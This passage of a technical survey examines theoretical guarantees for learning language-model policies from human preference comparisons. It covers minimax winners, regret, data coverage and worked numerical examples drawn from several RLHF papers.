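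The guarantee is more informative about competitors close to the reference policy. Suppose a competitor draws 16 responses from the reference policy and returns one of them, chosen by any rule. It can't make any response more than 16 times as likely as the reference policy does, so its divergence is at most ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. With β = 0.05 and g = 0, the competitor wins at most 57% of comparisons. But a competitor that always gives one particular long text may have a divergence of 100 nats or more. The bound on its margin is at least 5, but no margin can exceed 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any result.

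## What data each guarantee needs

Self-play needs a judge to compare any responses the learner produces. Offline, the set of comparisons is fixed, so the guarantee depends on which responses the reference policy π_ref generated. Data that covers one good policy is enough for a regret bound, but a minimax-winner bound also needs data on the opponents that might beat the learner's policy.

### How a reward fills gaps in the data

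Under the Bradley–Terry model, the χPO algorithm of Huang and colleagues learns a policy whose reward is nearly as high as that of any policy the data covers well. If the data covers the highest-reward policy well, and the learned policy π̂ has a reward within 0.1 of that policy's, then π̂ is at most 0.1 worse than any other policy, even one whose responses never appear in the data.

A reward also constrains comparisons that nobody has made. If judges are indifferent between responses a and b, the two have equal rewards, so any other response d must be equally likely to be preferred to a as to b. The choice between a and b therefore makes no difference against d, even if the learner has no data on whether d is better than both. Under general preferences, d might tie with a but always beat b, and comparisons between a and b would not reveal this.

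### A response that never appears

Huang and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem, their Theorem 7.1. There is one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. The reference policy gives a and b equally often, may give c the rest of the time, and never gives d. Judges are indifferent among a, b and c. The results against d depend on which of two preference functions is the true one:

| | d against a | d against b | d against c |
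|---|---|---|---|
| **Instance 1** | tie | d always wins | c always wins |
| **Instance 2** | d always wins | tie | d always wins |

Always answering a is a minimax winner in instance 1, because a ties with every response. Always answering b is a minimax winner in instance 2 for the same reason. The theorem measures coverage by the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y. If π_ref gives a and b half the time each, this ratio is only 2 for either winner, so the data covers both winners well.

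But the learner can't tell from the data which instance is the true one. Every recorded comparison is between responses that tie, so in both instances each label is equally likely to favor either response. Only comparisons with d could distinguish the instances, and π_ref never generated d. The learner must therefore behave the same way in both, even if it knows that one of these two preference functions is correct.

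No single policy does well in both. Let π(a), π(b), π(c) and π(d) be the probabilities with which the learner gives the four responses. Its worst-case losing margin g is:

- in instance 1, the larger of π(d) and π(b) − π(c), where c is the opponent that exploits d, and d is the opponent that exploits b;
- in instance 2, π(a) + π(c), where d is the opponent.

The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the two margins add up to at least

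½ · [π(d) + π(b) − π(c)] + π(a) + π(c) = ½ + ½ · π(a)

At least one of the margins is therefore 1/4 or more, which means a duality gap of at least 1/2. The theorem's bound on the expected gap is weaker, at 1/8, and holds for any algorithm and any number of comparisons. The printed proof omits policies that give a or c between a quarter and half of the time, but the calculation above covers every policy. A learner does best by answering b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each. Even then, in either instance, some opponent wins 62.5% of comparisons against it.

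The Bradley–Terry guarantee wouldn't protect the learner from an unseen response with a high reward either. But in that case the data wouldn't cover the best policy, and the infinite coverage coefficient in the bound would show this. In the construction, the learner fails even though the coefficient is 2.

A language model gives every string some positive probability, so d would eventually appear, but this may take a very long time. If π_ref gives d once in a million responses, there is an 82% chance that 100,000 comparisons include none between d and another response, so the expected duality gap is still at least 0.41 in one of the two instances.

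### Covering the opponents

Huang and colleagues also have a positive result for general preferences, with an algorithm called Iterative χPO. It has four steps:

1. Fit a preference function ℓ̂ to the n labelled comparisons by least squares. The fit uses a class ℒ of skew-symmetric functions that must contain the true one.
2. Start from π_ref. In each round, draw a response from the current policy and score every other response by its estimated margin over that one.
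3. Fit the next policy by regression on m unlabelled pairs of responses from π_ref, so that it favours responses with high scores but pays the χPO penalty for leaving π_ref.
4. After T rounds, return the average policy.

Only the first step uses human labels. The rest is self-play in the estimated game, which can take many rounds. With 10,000 labelled comparisons, 40,000 unlabelled pairs and V_max = 2 (V_max bounds the quantities that the regression fits), the theorem sets the number of rounds at 5,000, and each round fits a new policy.

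The proof shows why opponents matter. Let s² be the average squared error of ℓ̂ on pairs drawn from π_ref, and let C(π) be the coverage coefficient from the reward proof, the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) with a drawn from π. For a single prompt, reweighting both sides of the comparison gives

error in the estimated margin of π′ over π ≤ s · √( C(π′) · C(π) )

With a reward, the learner can estimate each policy's value separately, and each error involves only one coefficient. A margin depends on a pair of policies, so its error involves the product of their two coefficients. The penalty limits C(π) for the learner's own policy π, but no penalty on the learner can reduce C(π′), because the opponent π′ is whichever policy does best against the learner.

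Theorem 7.2 handles this by capping how far opponents may move from the reference policy. As before, D_χ²(π) = (C(π) − 1)/2. For any cap D_max ≥ 1, consider the opponents whose divergence is at most D_max on every prompt. Define the shortfall as the margin of the strongest opponent in the whole class Π over π̂, minus the margin of the strongest opponent under the cap. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

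duality gap of π̂ ≤ shortfall + D_max · [ V_max · log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||ℒ|/δ)/√n ]

This bound holds for every cap at once, so we can use the cap that makes it smallest. Raising the cap lets in more opponents and reduces the shortfall, but increases the statistical error. Suppose the bracket is 0.001, the strongest opponent has a divergence of 200, and another opponent has a divergence of 20 and a margin only 0.01 smaller. A cap of 200 gives a bound of 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, while a cap of 20 gives 0.01 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.03.

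The theorem therefore gives a strong guarantee if, for any policy the algorithm might return, the data covers an opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the strongest one. Huang and colleagues call this kind of requirement local coverage. It is stronger than covering one good policy but doesn't require data on every policy. The impossibility construction violates it because, in instance 1, only d beats a policy that always answers b, so the shortfall is 1 under any cap. A developer can't check the condition from the data alone, because the shortfall depends on how well opponents outside the data would do.

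An older condition, unilateral concentrability, comes from work on two-player games by Cui and Du. It asks the data to cover every pair in which one side plays the minimax winner and the other side plays anything at all. If w is the minimax winner, the coefficient is

C_uni = the largest value of [π(a | x) · w(b | x)] / [π_ref(a | x) · π_ref(b | x)], over policies π, prompts x and responses a and b

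These measures can differ widely. In the running example, the minimax winner gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Suppose the reference policy gives them 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. The minimax winner then has a coverage coefficient of 2.9. The policy furthest from the data, which always answers C, has a coefficient of 100 and a divergence of 49.5, so a cap of 49.5 leaves no shortfall. C_uni is about 1,429 because it counts the rare response C twice, once as a deviation and once as part of the winner.

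Poor coverage also increases the number of comparisons needed more here than under a reward. In the Bradley–Terry bound, the number needed for an error of ε grows like C(π*)/ε². When a cap D_max admits the whole class, Theorem 7.2 implies growth like D_max²/ε², although Huang and colleagues give the rate as D_max/ε². But the bound has no factor exponential in the range of the reward, because the algorithm never converts preferences to rewards.

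According to Huang and colleagues, the offline analysis in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* makes a similar assumption about coverage. The analysis aims for the winner of the game with a KL penalty. Its algorithm needs an explicit set of plausible preference functions and must search for the policy with the best worst case over that set, which takes too much computation in practice.

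### Fresh responses and unreliable labels

A learner can improve its coverage by collecting data as it trains. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm of this type. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and another from a base policy, which may be a fixed dataset or the current policy itself. The algorithm then fits the next policy so that the change in the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, divided by a step size, matches their difference in reward. If the fit is exact, this is the Hedge update from self-play.

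Gao and colleagues prove that, if each regression succeeds, the learner performs nearly as well as any policy that the collected data covers. They also extend the method to intransitive preferences, building on the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. If the regret bound holds only for covered policies, the bound on the learner's losing margin in the self-play game also holds only against those policies.

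Fresh data may still not include the missing opponent, d. If the starting policy and the base policy both give d zero probability, an exact update will never introduce it, because the update only multiplies that probability by some factor. The learner needs a deliberate way to try responses that its current policy leaves out.

The labels may also be unreliable, because some are wrong or have been altered to protect people's privacy. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by replacing the logarithmic loss in χPO, which has no upper limit, with a squared error on probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If a model gives a preference a 99.9% chance and a corrupted label contradicts it, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 and the squared error is just under 1.

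For privacy, a randomiser flips some labels before the learner sees them. At a privacy level of 1, it reports the true label with probability 73%, so a 70% preference looks like a 59% preference. The learner can correct for this by multiplying the observed margin over 50% by 2.16, but this also multiplies the noise, so the learner needs about 4.7 times as many labels for the same precision.

Corruption, by contrast, doesn't average out. An adversary who controls 5% of the labels can make a tie look like a margin of 0.05, however much data there is. If the corruption happens after the privacy step, the learner's rescaling increases this apparent margin to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues find that, in general, corruption after the privacy step gives worse bounds than corruption before it.

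Zhou and colleagues' main results assume the Bradley–Terry model and need coverage of only one policy. An iterative version handles general preferences, with guarantees they describe as analogous to those of Iterative χPO. The impossibility theorem also applies in that setting, because it holds even when every label is clean.

### Several steps, with a reward

So far, a policy has given a whole response at once. In a longer task, such as controlling a robot, the learner takes H actions in a row. Each action leads to a new state with some unknown probability, and the sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove both kinds of guarantee for this setting. They count the learner's attempts at the task separately from the comparisons it requests from people. People compare only trajectories that the learner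 has produced, since they may find artificial ones hard to judge.

When preferences come from a reward, Wang and colleagues place an interface between the judges and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards. The interface works as follows:

1. Make one attempt with random actions and keep the trajectory as a baseline.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, check all the reward functions that still fit the data. If they nearly agree on the difference between the new trajectory and the baseline, return that difference without asking anyone.
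3. If they disagree, ask judges to compare the two trajectories many times, and convert the share of wins into a difference in reward.
4. Discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

The reduction needs a known class of reward functions that contains the true one. The learner must also know the link function, whose slope must be at least some α > 0 over the range of reward differences. The learning algorithm must tolerate errors of up to some η in the rewards it receives.

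Under these conditions, the learner needs the same number of attempts as it would if it could observe rewards. The number of comparisons is of order d²/(α²η²), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the Eluder dimension of the class of reward functions. This number depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on the number of attempts. Asking judges about every attempt would take far more of their time, and training would have to pause for each answer.

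If total rewards range from 0 to 10 and the link is logistic, the slope α is so small that 1/α² is about 485 million. This factor grows exponentially with the reward range, as in the single-step case. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a more local measure of the slope would reduce it.

They also adapt a specific algorithm instead of wrapping an existing one. In each round it assumes the most favourable reward and transition probabilities that still fit the data, follows the best policy for them, and compares the resulting trajectory with the baseline. Its cumulative regret against the policy with the highest expected total reward is at most

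cost of learning the transitions + a constant · (H/α) · √(d · T · log(|ℛ|T/δ))

over T rounds, where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. For many standard problems the cost of learning the transitions also grows like √T, so the average regret shrinks like 1/√T. Compared with the interface applied to the same kind of algorithm, the number of comparisons falls from cubic to linear in d. But it now also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

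Rankings could save more of the judges' time. Under a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, ranking five copies of trajectory A and five of trajectory B gives five independent comparisons between A and B. Wang and colleagues doubt that this saving is real, because a person ranking ten trajectories is unlikely to judge identical copies independently.

### Why the link function matters

The link function must be known because the same preferences can fit different rewards under different links. Wang and colleagues describe a task that ends in one of three states. Judges prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time and s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time. Rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 fit these preferences under a logistic link, and rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 fit them equally well under a piecewise linear link.

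The learner chooses between a safe action, which always leads to s₂, and a gamble, which leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. The safe action has a reward of 0. The gamble's average reward is −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other one. So the best action depends on the link, and no number of comparisons among the three states can determine which link is right. (The paper prints the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make the safe action better in both cases.)

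The minimax winner doesn't depend on the link function. The gamble beats the safe action with probability 0.61 · 0.7 + 0.39 · 0.2 = 0.505, which is more than half, so always gambling is the minimax winner.

If the logistic link is correct, though, the minimax winner has a lower average reward than the safe action. The two goals therefore conflict even though a reward explains every preference. This can happen when the policy class is restricted, and here the learner can't choose s₁ directly. Wang and colleagues note that the minimax winner maximises reward when actions have no random effects.

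### Several steps, without a reward

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues turn the task into a game between two players, using two copies of the task. Each player controls one copy and can't affect the other. After H steps, a judge compares the two trajectories, and the result is the payoff. Each player's actions may depend only on what happened in their own copy, because a policy for the original task wouldn't have access to the other one. In an equilibrium of this game, both players follow a minimax winner of the original task.

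The game is easiest to solve when judges look only at how an attempt ends, such as the state of a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. The players can then spar as before, but on a multi-step task instead of a single response. Each runs a no-regret algorithm for tasks whose rewards change between attempts. At the end of each attempt, the judge picks a winner, who gets a reward of 1, while the loser gets 0.

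If the regret over N rounds is at most βN^(1−c), then N = (4β/ε)^(1/c) rounds are enough for an ε-approximate minimax winner. Wang and colleagues measure the duality gap in probabilities of winning, so ε is the worst-case losing margin. Up to logarithmic factors, their results for S states and A actions are:

| Preferences | Attempts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **From a reward, comparing single steps** | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
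| **General, comparing final states** | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |

In the first row, ε is a shortfall in total reward, so the same ε gives a different guarantee in each row. With a reward, the interface can stop asking the judges once it has estimated the reward accurately enough. In the game, the learner needs a verdict in every round because the payoffs depend on the opponent's latest policy. The second row has no factor of 1/α², however, because the game doesn't require recovering a reward from the verdicts.

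There may be too many states to list. If known d-dimensional features describe the transitions and payoffs, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues use needs on the order of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ attempts, so halving ε multiplies the number of attempts by 128.

Algorithms that need a reward for each step no longer apply when judges consider whole trajectories. Wang and colleagues instead adapt an algorithm for games in which players see only part of the state. It assumes that the true preference function and the true transition probabilities each belong to a known class. The number of attempts it needs grows like 1/ε², with factors that depend on the complexity of both classes. A class of preference functions may be much harder to learn than a class of reward functions, because a preference function takes two trajectories as input instead of one.

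They conclude that learning from preferences is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. For general preferences, this means known algorithms for games are enough. They leave open whether an ordinary single-player problem could replace the game. Swamy and colleagues come close with a single learner, but its reward still changes whenever its policy does.

### What "general" preferences assume

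Papers on multi-step learning sometimes drop the reward and still assume that a best policy exists. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu et al., 2020) is an example given by Wang and colleagues. It has no explicit link function, but its structural conditions guarantee a Condorcet winner, so the preferences can't form a cycle at the top.

*Human-in-the-loop*, a 2022 paper by Xiaoyu Chen and co-workers, allows fully general preferences. It requires a policy π* that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy, which seems to be the same assumption, but Wang and colleagues point out that π* may be randomised. By the minimax theorem, such a policy always exists, and it is a minimax winner. Wang and colleagues add that the paper's algorithm takes too much computation even for tasks with few states.

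A regret bound can be uninformative even when its comparator is the minimax winner. Suppose the bound limits only the sum of the winner's margins over the learner's policies. In the running example, the minimax winner ties with each of the three responses, so a learner that always answers A has zero regret, but an opponent that always answers C beats it in 90% of comparisons. To rule this out, a bound has to include the opponents that do best against the learner. The self-play bound does this by taking the maximum over all competitors.

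## What a small gap says about the quality of a policy

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a learned policy π has a worst-case losing margin g(π) of at most 0.02. Then no competitor wins more than 51% of comparisons against π. If preferences come from a reward, a small margin also limits the policy's regret, but how tightly depends on the range of possible rewards.

### Converting a margin into a regret

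Assume the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, and let the competitor class contain the policy that gives the highest-reward response to every prompt. In terms of rewards, the preference function is

ℓ(x, a, b) = tanh([r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / 2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a rescaled logistic curve that runs from −1 to 1. Because this curve always rises, a competitor does best by giving the highest-reward response to each prompt, whatever π answers. The strongest competitor is therefore also the policy with the highest average reward, so both guarantees compare π with the same opponent.

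Let Δ be the shortfall of one of π's responses, which is the highest reward available for that prompt minus the reward of the response. Then

regret of π = the average of Δ

g(π) = the average of tanh(Δ/2)

For positive Δ, tanh(Δ/2) is never more than Δ/2. The curve also bends downwards, so between 0 and R it never falls below the straight line joining its endpoints, which has a slope of tanh(R/2)/R. Averaging both inequalities over π's responses gives

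2g(π) ≤ regret of π ≤ R · coth(R/2) · g(π)

where coth is 1/tanh. For a margin of 0.02, the limits are:

| Range of rewards, R | Smallest possible regret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

A policy comes close to the lower limit if all its responses fall short by the same small amount. It reaches the upper limit if each response is either the best possible or R worse. When R is 1 or 2, the two guarantees are almost interchangeable. For any R, a regret of at most 0.1 means a margin of at most 0.05, so no competitor wins more than 52.5% of comparisons.

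Both limits can fail if the class lacks the best policy. In the earlier pair of policies, the first has 0.1 more reward than the second on 98% of prompts and 5 less on the rest. If the class contains only these two and their mixtures, the first has a regret of 0.002 and a margin of zero, while the second has zero regret but a margin of 0.03.

### A very bad answer on 2% of prompts

Suppose π gives the best response on 98% of prompts and a response whose reward is 10 lower on the other 2%. Judges prefer the best policy's response almost every time on that 2%, and the two policies tie on the remaining prompts. The margin is therefore 0.02 and the regret is 0.2.

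If the bad responses fall short by 100 instead, the regret rises to 2, but the margin stays at 0.02 because judges can't prefer the best response more than 100% of the time. A policy that falls 0.04 short on every prompt also has a margin of 0.02. A developer who knows only the margin can't tell these three policies apart.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small margin g limits how often bad answers occur. The share of responses that fall short by s or more is at most g/tanh(s/2), so a margin of 0.02 allows at most 2.6% to fall short by 2 or more, while a regret of 0.2 allows up to 10%. For very large shortfalls, regret is the stronger limit. A regret of 0.2 allows at most 0.2% of responses to fall short by 100 or more, while a margin of 0.02 allows 2%.

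This advantage of regret is useful only if a shortfall of 100 is really worse than one of 10. Judges would choose the bad response about once in 22,000 comparisons if it fell 10 short, and about once in 10⁴³ if it fell 100 short. No experiment could distinguish these rates by comparing the two responses directly. An experimenter could instead use a series of intermediate responses, each with a reward 1 higher than the last, and judges would prefer each to the one before it 73% of the time. But adding up a hundred of these steps relies on the logistic link being right at every step.

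Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large shortfall means that judges reliably notice the difference, but the answer may still be harmless. A wrong sum that every judge spots produces a large shortfall, while a wrong drug dose that looks plausible may produce a small one if half the judges miss it. Neither guarantee corrects for this, because both rely on the same judges.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes a family of scores that includes both average reward and the win rate. Each score applies an increasing function h to the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to an opponent's, then averages the result. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. If h converts it to log-odds, the score equals the average reward under the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so raising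 a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts about as much as raising one from 50% to 91%. For the win rate, the first change adds 0.9 percentage points and the second adds 41.

### Equal margins, different results against a baseline

Without a reward, the inequality above doesn't apply, and two policies with the same margin can differ greatly in quality. Suppose a company currently uses policy C and is considering A and B. Judges are indifferent between A and B, but they prefer A to C 95% of the time and B to C only 51% of the time. If the competitor class consists of these three policies and their mixtures, A and B each beat or tie every competitor, so both are exact minimax winners with a margin of zero. Yet A would be a clear improvement on C, while B would barely improve on it.

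The Bradley–Terry model rules this out for a single prompt, since a tie between A and B means that they have equal rewards and so do equally well against C. More generally, a reward shortfall of Δ lowers the probability of winning against any opponent by at most tanh(Δ/4), which is less than tanh(Δ/2). If the best policy is in the class, a policy with a margin of 0.02 therefore has a win rate within 2 percentage points of the best policy's, whatever the baseline. Under general preferences, the same margin guarantees only that the policy wins at least 49% of the time against the baseline.

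Exact ties are rare, but approximate guarantees have the same problem even when there is no tie. If judges prefer A to B 50.5% of the time, A is the only exact minimax winner, and B loses to A by a margin of 0.01. An algorithm with a guarantee of ε = 0.01 may return either one.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) treats a policy with a duality gap of zero as the Nash policy. This is correct when there is only one such policy, as in the regularised game. Huang and colleagues note that a preference game may have several minimax winners, and in their impossibility theorem they use the one the data covers best. A developer with several near-winners could likewise choose the one that does best against the policy now in use.

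Regret can have several optima too. Swamy and colleagues describe a choice between two options, each of which half the judges prefer. A reward maximiser will almost always give one of them, and a tiny error in the fitted rewards determines which. If the true rewards are equal, regret is zero whether a policy always gives the first option, always gives the second or mixes the two, even though users would see very different behaviour. But these policies also do equally well against any third option, which isn't guaranteed for two minimax winners under general preferences.

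### When a new competitor joins the class

In the running example, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 90%. If the class contains only A and B, always answering A has a margin of zero and always answering B has a margin of 0.2. If the class also contains C, the margin of A rises to 0.8 because A usually loses to C, while the margin of B stays at 0.2. Adding C therefore makes A go from looking better than B to looking much worse, although the two policies and the judges' preferences between them are the same.

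Regret also depends on the policy class. If a new policy has 0.5 more average reward than the previous best, every existing policy's regret rises by 0.5, so their order and the differences between them stay the same. A developer who ranked ten models by average reward can therefore keep that ranking when adding an eleventh, but must recalculate a ranking by margin, which requires comparing the new model with all ten.

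*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) similarly warns that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies doesn't generally carry over to another. The paper considers settings in which the feasible set keeps changing, so it aims to learn each stakeholder's utilities accurately enough to reuse them with any set. The equivalent for general preferences would be an accurate estimate of the whole preference function, including results for pairs that the current class never produces.

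A class that is too small causes the opposite problem. If the only competitors are slight variations of π, its margin will probably be small whatever its quality. A reader therefore needs to know which policies were in the class, just as a reader of a regret bound needs to know the comparator.

### Updates that lead back to the start

A developer may test each new version of a model only against the current one and release the new version if judges prefer it. In the running example, this rule leads to the same cycle as the simplest form of self-play. C replaces A, B replaces C, and A replaces B, so after three successful tests the developer is back at the first version.

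This can happen even when every preference comes from a reward. Suppose there are three equally common prompts and three policies with these rewards:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First policy** | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Second policy** | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| **Third policy** | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The second policy beats the first on prompts 2 and 3, the third beats the second on prompts 1 and 3, and the first beats the third on prompts 1 and 2. Each wins about 67% of comparisons with its predecessor. But all three have an average reward of 10, so a developer who could measure it would make none of the three updates. A series of updates that each increase average reward can't lead back to the original policy.

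A developer without a reward can avoid the loop by keeping the old versions and testing each update against all of them. In the running example, this shows that B loses to A. But rejecting every update that loses to some earlier version would leave the developer with C, whose worst loss of 0.4 is twice B's. The developer would do better to choose B, which has the smallest worst loss, or to mix the versions in the proportions that make every loss zero.

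Self-play guarantees have a related limitation, because they cover the averaged policy and not the latest one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the average regularised regret of a sequence of policies is at least the losing margin of the averaged policy and at most the average of the individual policies' losing margins.

### Searching for the strongest opponent

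An experimenter can show that g(π) is at least 0.2 by finding one opponent that wins 60% of comparisons with π, but showing that it is at most 0.2 requires showing that no opponent wins more than 60%. Each test against a particular opponent gives only a lower limit on g(π), even if π has already beaten many others.

The most direct search is to freeze π and train an opponent to beat it. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the opponent receives a reward when a judge prefers its response. If the opponent wins 60% of the time, g is at least 0.2. If it doesn't, π may be hard to beat or the training may have been poor. Chance can also make an opponent look better than it is. If an experimenter tests 100 opponents on 512 prompts each, and all of them truly tie with π, the best will appear to win about 55.5% of the time. The experimenter should therefore test the selected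 opponent again on new prompts.

One way to search with less compute is to sample many responses to each prompt from an existing model and find the one that does best against π. The Best-of-Nash algorithm in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses such samples to build a policy. It draws N responses from a base policy, compares every pair with a learned preference model, and solves the resulting game by linear programming. With N = 16, that takes 120 comparisons per prompt. An experimenter could use the same comparisons to find the strongest sampled opponent. But if the base policy gives a response once in 1,000 samples, 16 samples have only a 1.6% chance of including it, so this search easily misses rare opponents.

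Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the duality gap is at most three times the preference model's error multiplied by the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. The policy with the largest coefficient always gives the base policy's rarest response, so this coefficient is one divided by that response's probability. If the rarest response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the preference model's error is 0.01, the bound is 30. They measure payoffs as probabilities of winning, so the gap can't exceed 1 and a bound of 30 gives no information. They also construct problems in which no algorithm can improve on the general bound by more than a constant factor.

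In experiments on three preference datasets, both of their algorithms achieved much higher win rates than the base model, and on the summarisation dataset they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. These results are useful, but they don't limit how often an untested opponent would win.

Experimenters can measure the gap exactly if the problem is small enough to list every response. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) plots a regularised duality gap for algorithms on problems of this kind. For its language-model experiments, the paper replaces human annotators with a small language model fine-tuned on public preference data, and treats that model's choices as the true preferences. A model judge makes it practical to search for strong opponents. But an opponent trained against a model judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so people would need to confirm a high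 win rate.

### Reading a table of win rates

The summarisation experiment of Huang and colleagues is typical of how papers report results. GPT-4o compared the summaries of each χPO and DPO model with those in a fixed dataset on 512 prompts, with the order shuffled. The full set of win rates, with standard errors over three training runs, was:

| β | Passes | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
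| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With this judge and this opponent, χPO clearly tolerates long training and a weak penalty better than DPO does. In the first row, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO, the difference is too small to be meaningful. They also tuned two settings for χPO that DPO doesn't have. The results also depend on when training stops, since DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass through the data and then fell.

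The table does show that some margins are large. DPO's final model lost 99.5% of comparisons with the dataset summaries, so if a competitor could reproduce those summaries, the model's worst-case margin is at least 0.99. By the same reasoning, and ignoring sampling error, the margin is at least 0.24 for the DPO model that won 38% and at least 0.04 for the χPO model that won 48%. For models that won more than half of their comparisons, the table gives no lower limit above zero. It gives no useful upper limit for any model, because an untested opponent might beat them all.

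The table also doesn't prove that χPO would win a direct comparison with DPO. In the running example, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, while C beats B in 30%. With B as the baseline, A would rank far above C, even though judges prefer C to A 90% of the time. Such a reversal is unlikely between a model that wins half its comparisons and one that wins almost none, but only direct comparisons can rule it out.

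The experiment does not test the minimax-winner theorem of Huang and colleagues, because it used the version of χPO that assumes a Bradley–Terry reward, not the iterative version for general preferences. The models also wrote their summaries by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. This is reasonable for testing a policy that aims for high reward, but it would remove the randomness that a minimax winner may need. In the running example, the exact minimax winner gives B with probability 4/7. Under greedy decoding, it would always answer B and lose to A 60% of the time.

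### Arguments for doing without a scale

Supporters of the minimax guarantee can reply that people can observe which response wins a comparison but not its reward. Zhang and Ranganath make this argument precise by placing two requirements on a score. It must rise when judges become more likely to prefer the policy's response, and it must weight prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses by how often each occurs. They prove that the only scores meeting both requirements are the averages described earlier, which apply an increasing function h to each preference probability. This rules out scoring a model by how accurately it ranks stored pairs of responses, because the model may rarely give those responses itself.

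The theorem supports win rates against a stated opponent, but g uses whichever opponent is strongest against π, so g doesn't meet the second requirement. In the running example, the margins of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average, weighted by the minimax winner's probabilities, is 0.4, but the minimax winner has a margin of zero. An experimenter can observe each win rate that enters into g, but can't observe the maximum over all competitors or the highest possible average reward.

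The theorem also leaves the choice of h and the opponent open. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the same policy maximises every one of these scores against every opponent. But the best policy depends on these choices under general preferences. In the running example, the best response to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B. Zhang and Ranganath add that it isn't obvious why a preference game should always use unaltered win probabilities.

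Another defence is that "no competitor beats this policy by much" is meaningful without any scale of quality. If g is at most 0.02, no proposed replacement would get more than 51% of the votes when each judge sees one randomly chosen prompt. Such a policy is hard to replace by majority vote, which is useful to know if rivals will keep proposing alternatives. The votes don't record how strongly anyone feels, but a bound on g has the same meaning for every task.

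A small gap shows how a policy compares with others, not how good it is. Dudík and colleagues point out that relative feedback doesn't measure an action's absolute quality. If every available answer is wrong, the least unpopular one may still have a margin of zero. If the judges can't tell good answers from bad and guess at random, every policy has a margin of zero. Regret has both weaknesses. The best of several wrong answers has zero regret, and so does every policy when the judges guess at random, because random guessing corresponds to equal rewards. These problems come from the judges and the available responses, so a reward model doesn't solve them.

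The remaining argument is that regret calculated under a false reward model doesn't measure anything real. The running example supports this, since always answering C has zero regret under the fitted rewards even though it loses to B.

The failure may also not show up in the data. If the data contains no comparisons between A and C, rewards of about 1.25 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C fit the other two preferences perfectly. The fitted model then predicts that judges prefer A to C 78% of the time, when they actually prefer C 90% of the time. A general preference model couldn't learn the missing preference from this data either, but it wouldn't infer it from the other two. The coverage condition in the minimax bound would also show the developer that data is missing.

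A false model can still identify the best policy. In the earlier case, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 65%, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires 78% for the last pair. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards are about 0.84 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. The order is correct, and A, which has zero fitted regret, beats both others. But the fitted regret of B is 0.21, while the true log-odds of A over B are 0.41, so the fitted regret understates how often A beats B.

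A developer can check for this before relying on a regret figure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any three responses should add up to zero. In the last example they add up to 0.63, compared with 3.45 in the running example. The check requires direct comparisons of all three pairs and is most useful for responses that the competing policies often give.

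## What each guarantee means when people disagree

Preference labels usually come from many people, who may value the same responses differently. Even if each person's labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, the pooled labels generally don't follow any such model.

### A reward that belongs to no one

Suppose half the judges have rewards of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the other half are indifferent among the three. The first half choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 98%, while the indifferent half choose at random. In the pooled labels, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69%, and A beats C 74%. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply that A beats C 83% of the time.

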